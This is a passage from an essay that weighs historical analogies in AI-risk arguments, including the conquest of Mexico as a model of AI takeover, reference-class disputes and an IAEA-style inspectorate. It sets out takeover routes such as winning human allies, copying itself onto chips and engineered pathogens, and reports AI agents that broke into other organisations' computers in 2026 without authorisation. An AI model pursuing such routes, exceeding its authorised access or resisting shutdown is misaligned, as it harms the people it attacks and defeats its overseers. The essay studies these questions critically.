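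Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, expected readers to suspect him of picking unusual successes. He replies that three such conquests, by men from one small region within a few decades, are unlikely to be a coincidence. He also knew about Cortés and Pizarro first, predicted that there would be similar stories from the same period, and found Afonso when he looked for one.

Searching for other conquerors is a fair test of whether other successes existed, but it leaves out the expeditions that failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, later marched into Florida with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, so he never closed the Red Sea to rival traders. In 1521, the year the Aztec capital fell, a Chinese fleet defeated the Portuguese at Tunmen, near present-day Hong Kong.

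### What won Mexico

In *Some Interpretive Ideas*, Fitch (2004) complains that world history textbooks present the collapse of the Aztec Empire as almost inevitable. Cortés came close to losing everything at least twice. To judge what his success implies about AI, one has to know which of his advantages mattered.

Cortés had better weapons than his opponents, but they were not enough to win the war alone. In 1519, on his way inland with 300 Spaniards, he fought the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs. According to HistoryNet, the Tlaxcalans surrounded his men and attacked them day and night. Steel and armour kept his losses down, and his guns and crossbows broke up charges. But an early musket took about a minute and a half to reload, and his porters could carry only enough ammunition for 7 to 12 hours of hard fighting. After several battles, 50 of his men were dead and most of the rest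 were wounded. HistoryNet judges that he could not have defeated the Tlaxcalans, let alone the Aztecs.

Cortés survived because the Tlaxcalans stopped fighting. They had been at war with the Aztecs for nearly sixty years, had lost their allies one by one, and were perhaps two decades from defeat. Two of their rulers were also competing for power, and the one who had opposed fighting Cortés gained the advantage. The Tlaxcalans had noticed that Spanish guns could break an enemy's line, which usually decided a battle in Mexican warfare. The Spaniards were too few to exploit a gap, but a Tlaxcalan army could advance through it.

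By the end, Spaniards made up at most 1 per cent of the forces fighting the Aztecs. HistoryNet calls the conquest a Tlaxcalan victory for which the Spaniards took credit. Hassig, in *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest*, similarly attributes the Aztec defeat mainly to the goals, organisation and divisions of the Indigenous peoples. He thinks historians have relied too much on accounts by the Spaniards, who had reason to exaggerate their own part.

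Other accounts give more credit to disease. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, a textbook, considers European viruses at least as significant as military technology. According to lecture notes from the University of Warwick, however, smallpox struck the capital only after the Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out on 30 June 1520 and killed half of them. The epidemic came while Cortés was regrouping and killed the new ruler, Cuitláhuac. By the time Cortés besieged the city the following year, it had also lost many of its defenders. A textbook quoted in the American Historical Association's *What the Textbooks Have to Say* also credits Spanish cannon and fresh troops from Cuba.

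Readers challenged Kokotajlo mainly on disease. He replied that smallpox killed Cortés's local allies as well as his enemies, and that Afonso succeeded without an epidemic. He also argued, with a rough calculation, that if disease had first killed 90 per cent of a society 10,000 times the size of the conquering force, the survivors would still have outnumbered the force by 1,000 to one. His critic answered that a society that loses nine tenths of its people also loses its chain of command, so it keeps much less than a tenth of its strength.

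Both of them put too much weight on the 90 per cent figure. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* gives it as the upper estimate for the fall in North America's Indigenous population after contact. Far fewer had died in Mexico by August 1521, which helps Kokotajlo's case there. Peru fits his case less well, because smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths started the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Afonso, the only one of the three conquerors to succeed without an epidemic, took ports and did not try to rule the empires around them.

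Kokotajlo himself emphasises strategic and diplomatic skill. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico, and he thinks the Spaniards benefited from having practised conquest elsewhere, as in the Canary Islands. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion. But Cortés badly misjudged the Tlaxcalans at first. He expected other armies to fight like those he had already beaten easily, and attacked a small party that the Tlaxcalans had sent to test his intentions. He was saved by their decision rather than his own. Much of what he learned about local politics also came from local people, above all his interpreter Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both Nahuatl and Maya.

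Tlaxcalan soldiers with Spanish support can explain the fall of Tenochtitlan, but not why Spain rather than Tlaxcala ended up ruling Mexico. Spanish rule probably owed more to the Spaniards who kept arriving by sea and to the epidemics that kept reducing the Indigenous population, including Spain's former allies. An argument about permanent AI takeover depends on the Spanish rule that followed rather than on the fall of the capital.

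| Factor | In Mexico | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| weapons | broke enemy lines but could not win alone | hacking, and software for military drones |
| disease | killed defenders and leaders; most Spaniards were immune | an engineered pathogen, which could not infect software |
| local allies | supplied nearly all the soldiers | people and governments who use AI against their rivals |
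| political knowledge | came from interpreters and earlier conquests | training on vast amounts of human writing |
| reinforcements | came by ship from Cuba and Spain | more copies of the AI, if it can get the chips |

Cortés's local allies have the clearest counterpart in the AI case. A government that fears its rival is in something like Tlaxcala's position and has a strong reason to accept powerful help, even from a source it does not fully understand. AI companies already promise customers an advantage over their competitors. An AI would also start with far more political knowledge than Cortés, who knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed.

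Disease is a much weaker match. The Spaniards spread smallpox without intending to, whereas an AI would have to design and release a pathogen, or persuade someone to do it. Whether it could depends on biology and laboratory security. An AI can copy itself much faster than Spain could send reinforcements by ship, but each copy needs hardware that people own and can usually switch off.

### Barnett's objection

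*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* also warns against resting an argument on analogies, and refers readers to a critique by Matthew Barnett. Barnett dislikes most analogies about AI risk and argues that people choose them for the feeling they produce. For example, the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which might seem charming and later maul the person who raised it. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever, which people also raise from infancy and which rarely attacks them. Both comparisons illustrate possible outcomes without giving a reason to expect them.

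Barnett thinks a bigger problem is that people can mistake a vivid picture for a model of how AI systems work and what would make them dangerous. Someone who imagines Cortés in Tenochtitlan is already picturing an invader with ambitions, a plan and a willingness to kill, though none of those details came from studying AI. He accepts that analogies can explain an idea or convey how someone sees a problem. But he thinks using them as evidence requires searching for all the relevant cases, including counterexamples, to find out how often the outcome occurs.

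Barnett expects AI systems to be "born directly into our society", where people will shape, inspect and select them. One critic replied that this is also an analogy, because it invites readers to think of children, and that an open comparison is easier to check than a hidden one. Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage as a picture, not an argument. Other readers said that nobody can think about a new subject without analogies, and that his "straightforward extrapolation" from current trends was also an intuition with no explicit model behind it.

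Another reply was that people should judge the point an analogy makes, however different the two things are overall. This is right, and it supports some uses of the conquest of Mexico. If somebody claims that a small force can never defeat a large society, Cortés is a counterexample, even though he was human. But Barnett's objection applies in full to the argument that an AI will probably take over because Cortés did.

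### Competing reference classes

One reader who largely agreed with Barnett proposed that people may use analogies freely but should treat them as weak evidence, which models and reference classes override. Answering one analogy with another is fair if both sides soon move on to how well each comparison fits.

But people also disagree about reference classes. Someone who fears takeover can count meetings between a much stronger society and a weaker one, in which the weaker side often lost control, while a sceptic can count the machines people have built, none of which has ever ruled its makers. A superintelligence would belong to both classes, so each side can choose the one that suits it and get almost any estimate it wants. The same reader likened such exchanges to tennis, and suggested that a reference class is useful only to the extent that both sides accept it. By that test, neither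 of these classes deserves to rank much above an analogy.

Another critic argues that people who fear superintelligence call it unlike anything before so that no historical evidence can count against them. This is a fair complaint against anyone who rejects every reassuring precedent and then cites Cortés, but it doesn't refute someone who explains which causes would be new. For example, steam engines could not make plans or copy themselves, so we can learn little from their history about machines that can.

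To make progress, the two sides would have to agree on a set of traits and then look for them. The conquest of Mexico suggests checking whether AI systems act against the wishes of the people in charge, can win human helpers, and can keep themselves supplied.

### What direct observation adds

There is now direct evidence about the first of these from the AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. Those incidents are better evidence about AI than any conquest because they involve AI itself, so no analogy is needed.

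These incidents show that capable systems sometimes do serious things their developers did not authorise, which people drawing the colonial analogies could previously only assume. They are not evidence that the systems were seeking lasting power, since an agent that breaks into a computer to complete a task may have no aim beyond that task. None of the agents gained control of a company or a government, or survived for long against people who were trying to stop them. Their position was like that of a Spanish force landing in Mexico without allies or supplies.

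More capable agents might be better at hiding or at making themselves useful to people who would protect them. Researchers can test directly for such abilities by checking whether a system can recruit helpers, obtain computing power or resist being shut down. Success would be good reason to worry even if the Tlaxcalans had killed Cortés in 1519, while repeated failure at all three would be a better reason for reassurance about that system than any flaw in the analogy with his conquest.

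## How inference from past cases goes wrong, and how to test it

Kokotajlo picked conquests that succeeded, Harrison picked technologies that people restrained, and the essay on thirteen risks picked safeguards that failed. All three started from an outcome and looked for its causes. Scholars of war and revolution often do the same, and some of them have worked out how this distorts their conclusions. Their criticisms apply almost unchanged to arguments about AI.

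### Choosing cases by their outcome

Selection bias is error that arises when the choice of cases, or their survival, depends on how they turned out. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) illustrates it with research on economic growth. Scholars who wanted to know why some poor countries had grown quickly mostly studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five had kept their trade unions weak during the years of fastest growth, so many scholars concluded that controlling workers helps an economy to grow. But they could not tell from these successes alone whether countries that failed to grow quickly had also kept their unions weak.

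Geddes graded both slow- and fast-growing developing countries on how much they repressed workers, from 1 (free unions and legal strikes) to 4 (banned unions or severe violence against workers). She compared the grades with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Slow-growing countries repressed workers about as often as fast-growing ones.

In East Asia alone, however, repression was associated with faster growth, and the difference was statistically significant. A specialist who studied every country in the region could select for fast growth without realizing it, because East Asian economies grew by 5.2 per cent a year on average, against 2.2 per cent in Latin America and 1.0 per cent in Africa. Kokotajlo's sample has the same defect, because all three of his conquerors came from one small region within a few decades. His conclusions about Spanish and Portuguese expeditions around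 1500 may not apply to small forces in general.

Geddes also retested a well-known theory of revolution from Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979). Skocpol argued, mainly from France, Russia and China, that foreign military pressure sets off a revolution in countries with certain kinds of landowners and villages. She checked her claims about landowners and villages against some countries without revolutions, but she didn't check the effect of foreign pressure that way. Geddes found nine Latin American countries that met Skocpol's conditions for landowners and villages. She then looked for revolutions in the 20 years after any of them lost a war and suffered invasion or loss of territory.

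| | Revolution | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| defeat in the previous 20 years | 1 | 7 |
| no such defeat | 2 | all other periods |

The two revolutions without a defeat are weak evidence against Skocpol's theory, because it also covers threats milder than a lost war. The seven defeats without a revolution are much harder to reconcile with it, though Geddes accepts that other scholars might define the terms differently.

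People who expect a serious AI accident to lead to regulation are making the same kind of claim. They usually cite disasters that governments responded to, such as Fukushima. To test the claim, they would have to fill in all four cells of the table by also finding disasters that changed nothing, rules that came without a disaster, and cases with neither a disaster nor new rules. The climate campaigner who brought up Hurricane Sandy and the floods in Pakistan had started to list disasters that changed nothing.

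Cases chosen by outcome still have uses. Geddes recommends them for working out in detail how an outcome came about and for suggesting possible causes. They can also refute a claim that some condition is necessary, because one exception is enough. The conquests Kokotajlo describes do this.

### Where the story stops

A writer can also select an outcome by choosing the year the story ends. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that inflation could let rival groups put off a violent confrontation, and that they would eventually learn to do without inflation. His figures for Chile ended in 1961. Inflation had reached 84 per cent in 1955 but was 5 per cent in 1960 and 10 per cent in 1961, so the groups seemed to have learned. When Geddes extended the series to 1972, she found no lasting decline. A conservative government's policies had produced the two low years, and in 1973 the army seized power.

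In October 2026, Tooze complained that familiar analogies console people, partly because the past cases ended well. People who warn of a new fascism are invoking a movement that lost, and those who compare the present with the Cold War remember that the West won. Nobody has to state the happy ending, and Tooze thinks it is more soothing when left unstated. He asks whether people would use these comparisons so casually if the endings were nightmares. He also points out that they talk about the Manhattan Project much more than about Hiroshima.

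The mechanism is plausible and is another form of Hirschman's mistake. The history of nuclear weapons sounds reassuring partly because the account ends in 2026. The same history would not have been reassuring if it had ended in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis.

The charge is only partly right about arguments over AI. Writers choose comparisons with the Aztecs, the Aboriginal communities of Australia and Stalin's victims in order to alarm, since all of them met terrible ends. Tooze anticipates a different reply, that a consoling story may rally people for a fight they could win. He accepts this but worries that such stories make people underestimate the danger and how new their situation is. A few months earlier, in *What times are these?*, he had complained that a panel in Berlin answered a question about crisis with old promises.

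His advice to think in radically new terms is hard to follow, and he does not quite manage it himself. He describes the AI boom by combining *Dr Strangelove*, the greedy financier Gordon Gekko from *Wall Street*, and *The Big Short*. Ferguson (2026), in *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, recalls having declared history "pretty much dead" and turns to science fiction for guidance about AI. Both historians replaced historical analogies with fictional ones, which are worse because a screenwriter or novelist can choose any ending.

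### Choosing the historian

Few people who write about AI have worked in the archives on Cortés or the Kaiser, so they depend on historians, who disagree with one another. Lustick (1996), in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, pointed out that social scientists are more easily convinced by accounts that match what their theory leads them to expect. Even when they are honest, they treat such an account as the record of what happened, and then find that it confirms the theory.

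The outbreak of the First World War is the best example in security studies of a case being used to test ideas it inspired. According to *The New History of World War I*, the war largely inspired several of the field's main ideas about how states slide into conflict, including the security dilemma. Scholars then often tested explanations built on those ideas against the same war. Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, call this kind of circularity a potentially serious problem.

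The problem is more serious if the old account of the past case was wrong. Lieber, in *The New History of World War I* (2007), argues that German leaders started the war to dominate Europe, knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. He rejects the view that they lost control of events or attacked for fear that their enemies would move first. But his account may not last either. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes a century of debate in which every consensus has been fragile. In 2012, Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* again spread responsibility among several governments.

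Someone who fears that AI companies are sliding into a disaster none of them wants will find a close analogue in Clark's book on 1914 but not in Lieber's article. Historians also emphasize different causes of the Spanish victory in Mexico, so a writer worried about engineered pandemics can cite those who stress smallpox, and one worried about people helping AI can cite those who stress the Tlaxcalans who fought alongside the Spanish.

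Cirone and Spirling note in *Turning History into Data* that governments and elites decide what to write down and what to keep, so the surviving records are probably not a random sample. *Reading History Forward* describes how knowing the outcome also leads researchers to select evidence one-sidedly.

The political scientist Jørgen Møller has tried to turn Lustick's warning into practical advice. Møller (2022), in *The Problem of History*, asks his colleagues to treat history as an interpretation, often speculative and incomplete, of a past that nobody can observe. Broadstreet's *The Problem of History Revisited* gives five rules:

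- rely mainly on professional historians, because social scientists may already have picked evidence to suit a theory
- prefer recent work to old work
- check that the historian defines the important terms as you do
- use specific concepts and avoid loose ones such as "feudalism", which historians have applied to China and Europe and then withdrawn from both
- give page numbers, so that others can check

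Møller admits that he has often broken these rules in his own research, and says that academic life rewards clear findings over uncertain ones. Policy writing does too. Someone with an hour to read about 1914 could at least find one serious historian who disagrees with the account they prefer, and ask whether the analogy still holds if that historian is right.

### Twelve wars in sixteen rivalries

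A common response to worries about relying on a single case is to collect more cases. The political scientist Graham Allison did this for what he calls the Thucydides Trap, the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The name comes from the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. Allison lists 16 such rivalries since the late fifteenth century and finds that 12 ended in war. He uses the pattern to warn about China and the United States, whose rivalry now includes competition over AI.

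Suppose that the rivalries were independent random draws, like tosses of a biased coin. The best estimate of the coin's bias is 12 out of 16, or 75 per cent. Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95 per cent interval around it. For *k* wars in *n* cases:

centre = (k + 1.92) ÷ (n + 3.84) = 13.92 ÷ 19.84 = 0.702

half-width = 1.96 ÷ (n + 3.84) × √(k(n − k) ÷ n + 0.96) = 0.0988 × √3.96 = 0.197

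The interval therefore runs from about 51 to 90 per cent. Allison has written that war is "almost always the result" when one great power threatens to displace another. His count is compatible with that claim, but almost equally compatible with war breaking out half the time.

Even this interval is too narrow, because the 16 rivalries are not independent. Britain took part in half of them, and the settlement of one war with Germany helped cause the next. Carpenter (2023), in *Just How Much of History Is Countable*, reports critics' view that "Votes, wars, protests, and petitions do not statistical samples make."

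Scholars also dispute which events belong on the list, and each choice changes the result. Joseph Nye, another political scientist, asked whether Germany's challenge to Britain should count as one case or two. Japan in 1941 is a doubtful case because its economy was a fraction of the size of America's and it was in no position to displace the United States. Peaceful cases are easier to overlook than wars. Allison includes Germany's rise within Europe since 1990, which caused no war, so he could also have included China overtaking Japan as East Asia's largest economy around 2010.

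| Cases counted | Wars | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison's list | 12 of 16 | 75% | 51–90% |
| the two world wars with Germany merged, Japan in 1941 left out | 10 of 14 | 71% | 45–88% |
| the same, with China and Japan added | 10 of 15 | 67% | 42–85% |
| only rivalries before nuclear weapons | 12 of 14 | 86% | 60–96% |
| only rivalries since | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0–66% |

The last two rows matter most for the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. Someone who thinks deterrence has kept the peace since 1945 will set aside the first 14 cases and use only the last two, while someone who thinks the peace was luck will keep all 16. Counting more cases cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what caused the peace.

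Even an undisputed 75 per cent would not show that the rise of a new power leads to war, because great powers have fought for many other reasons. To isolate the effect, Allison would need to compare that figure with the rate of war between great powers whose relative strength was stable, just as Geddes needed the slow-growing economies.

### One nuclear age

Many arguments about AI depend on a single past case. A popular one is that humanity got through the nuclear age, so it can manage dangerous technology. Imagine an optimist who thinks the chance of avoiding nuclear war from 1945 until now was 95 per cent, and a pessimist who thinks it was 50 per cent. There was no nuclear war, which was more likely on the optimist's view, but only by a factor of

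0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9

Someone who began by giving each view an even chance should now give the optimist's view 1.9 ÷ 2.9, or about 66 per cent, which is a small shift. Humanity would have to survive five separate nuclear ages to make the optimist's view 20 times as credible as the pessimist's, since 1.9 to the fifth power is about 25. Survival counts heavily against anyone who thought the chance of survival was only 5 per cent, because the factor is then 19.

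Counting 80 peaceful years as 80 observations does not strengthen the evidence. A 50 per cent chance of peace over 80 years is the same as a risk of about 0.87 per cent a year, and a 95 per cent chance is the same as about 0.06 per cent a year. Multiplying the yearly chances of peace over 80 years gives 50 and 95 per cent again, so the factor is still 1.9. Events during those years can be more informative than the absence of war. We would expect more near misses, such as the one in 1962 when a submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo, if the risk was high.

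Historians also face survivorship, in which events themselves determine which cases remain to be studied. Geddes gives the example of a sixteenth-century military innovation. If stronger neighbours absorbed every state that failed to adopt it, a researcher who studied all the states that existed in the eighteenth century would find that every one had it. Because no states without the innovation remained for comparison, it could seem to have made no difference.

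In the extreme case, where a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone who looks back will find that humanity survived, whether the chance of survival was 95 per cent or 50. Some philosophers conclude that survival is no evidence for either figure, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the higher one by 1, not 1.9. John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests otherwise. A prisoner finds that fifty marksmen have all missed him. He could not have observed any other outcome, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss.

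The dispute hardly matters for nuclear weapons, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them and a factor of 1.9 was weak evidence anyway. It matters more for a superintelligence that might leave no survivors. People could only ever observe that no technology has yet wiped out humanity, so that observation is a poor reason for confidence that the next one won't.

### Lists, questions and rival cases

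Richard Neustadt, who had studied the swine flu affair, and Ernest May set out a procedure for busy officials in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before anyone mentions history, the officials sort what they believe about the present into what is known, unclear and presumed. They then list the likenesses and differences for each analogy that comes up. The order matters because analogies tend to make presumptions look like facts. In 1976, officials knew that a new virus had spread at Fort Dix but only presumed that it could kill on the scale of the 1918 flu.

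Neustadt and May also ask what new information would change a presumption. They call this "Alexander's question", after the CDC adviser who asked it about swine flu. Someone using an analogy would answer it by stating in advance an observation that would defeat the analogy.

In *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (2005), Alexander George and Andrew Bennett describe a slower method for researchers, called "structured, focused comparison". It is structured because the researcher writes down general questions and asks the same ones of every case, and focused because the questions cover only the aspects of each case that bear on the problem. Asking the same questions makes it harder to praise one institution for its inspectors and another for its budget without asking about the second one's inspectors.

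Both methods work better with several rival analogues, preferably including one that ended differently. A second analogue at least shows which conclusions depended on the choice of the first. Two of the works Hatz reviewed use rival analogues for AI. Allen and Chan (2017) compared how the American government managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. Barnhart (2022) looked at the Space Race, where prestige drove much of the competition, as it may between the United States and China today.

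### Testing the claim that an IAEA for AI would work

The claim that an AI counterpart to the IAEA "would work" is too vague to test, so it needs a definite meaning. One reasonable version is that international inspectors would detect a large, secret training run early enough for other governments to respond. Neustadt and May's first step gives these lists:

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
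| training the largest models takes many thousands of advanced chips | how quickly that number is falling | dangerous abilities come only from very large training runs |
| few companies make such chips | how many chips are already untraceable | a secret project could not split the work among many small sites |
| people can copy a finished model | whether Washington and Beijing would admit inspectors | governments would act on a report of cheating |

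The claim depends on everything in the right-hand column, and the IAEA's history bears only on the last entry, where North Korea is discouraging.

AI and nuclear technology both have peaceful and military uses, could do enormous harm, and depend on scarce physical inputs. Only the scarce inputs help to explain how nuclear inspectors succeed. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, a Chinese article on the trap of the nuclear analogy, explain why the other two likenesses are so persuasive. AI and nuclear technology each stand out from the other technologies of their time, so people look for something they share. But two technologies can both stand out without being alike in other ways, just as the tallest children in two different schools can.

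Su and Jia also identify an important difference between nuclear inspection and AI oversight. Nuclear inspectors know what the danger is but not where it is, because everyone agrees that several kilograms of missing plutonium could become a bomb. With AI, they argue, regulators and developers are equally ignorant, because nobody can say in advance what harm a system will do or where. This is somewhat overstated, since developers and governments can test a model for particular abilities, such as breaking into computers. Still, the difference means that counting is not enough, because inspectors who found an undeclared model would still have to work out whether it was dangerous.

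A researcher can easily choose the rival analogues without looking at how they turned out, because there are three main global treaties on weapons of mass destruction. They can then ask the same questions about each.

| | Nuclear weapons (1968) | Chemical weapons (1993) | Biological weapons (1972) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do inspectors check? | uranium and plutonium | weapons stocks and chemical plants | nothing; there are no inspectors |
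| Do the main limits bind the strongest states? | no | yes | yes |
| How did serious cheating come to light? | Iraq's after a war, North Korea's through inspections | Syria's after attacks, which inspectors investigated | the Soviet Union's through defectors, after an anthrax leak |

Inspectors under the chemical treaty helped the United States and Russia keep a promise that both already wanted to make, whereas neither the United States nor China has decided that it would be better off without the most powerful AI. Washington and Moscow had agreed as early as 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of what they had. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks under inspection in 2017, and the United States in 2023. The lack of a similar agreement on AI limits the treaty's use as a model, even though it looks like a better one than the IAEA because it covers the great powers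 and its inspectors visit private companies whose products are mostly harmless.

The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. The lack of inspectors may have made this possible, but germs are also harder to find and count than plutonium, and they multiply, as software does when it is copied. Inspectors might have failed too, and three treaties are too few to tell whether they would have.

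The last step is to say what would show that the claim is false. Willing governments could hide ten large training runs and let a trial team look for them, using only the powers that a treaty would grant. If the team missed more than two or three, the claim would be false even for governments that cooperate. It would also be false if a developer matched the best models of the day with perhaps a few hundred chips, because inspectors could not watch every computer room of that size.

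The claim does not pass as it stands. A narrower claim does better, which is that inspectors could probably help the great powers verify an agreement they wanted to keep, as long as training the most dangerous models takes a conspicuous number of chips. None of the three treaties gives any reason to think that setting up an inspectorate would make those powers want an agreement.

### Whether careful analogies are better than none

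Allison and Ferguson argued in 2016 that the American president needs a council of historical advisers. They are leading advocates of "applied history", the deliberate use of past cases to inform present decisions. The main argument for it is that leaders will use analogies anyway, so they should use them carefully. Truman, for example, had chosen his analogy before his plane landed in Washington.

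Hatz makes the same argument about AI, since policymakers already use the nuclear comparison. Su and Jia want policymakers to move beyond it, but their explanation of its appeal suggests that this won't happen. They say that several prominent scholars of AI and international security spent years studying nuclear weapons first, and so know nuclear cases best.

Careful methods can also make a bad analogy more persuasive. A list of 16 rivalries looks more scientific than an anecdote about Athens, so readers may trust it too much. McGeorge Bundy carefully examined the analogy to Dien Bien Phu in 1965, but few of his colleagues did the same for Korea. A procedure that people apply only to analogies they dislike may be worse than none, because it lets them feel rigorous.

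There is little evidence on whether using analogies in a disciplined way improves decisions. Neustadt and May taught their procedure to officials for years, but there seems to be no controlled trial of it. The closest evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. About an hour of training, which included advice to look for comparable past cases, made forecasters roughly 6 to 11 per cent more accurate. But the training also covered several other techniques, and most of the questions could be answered within a year or so, unlike questions about superintelligence.

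The lists are at least cheap, and in March 1976 they would have taken an afternoon.
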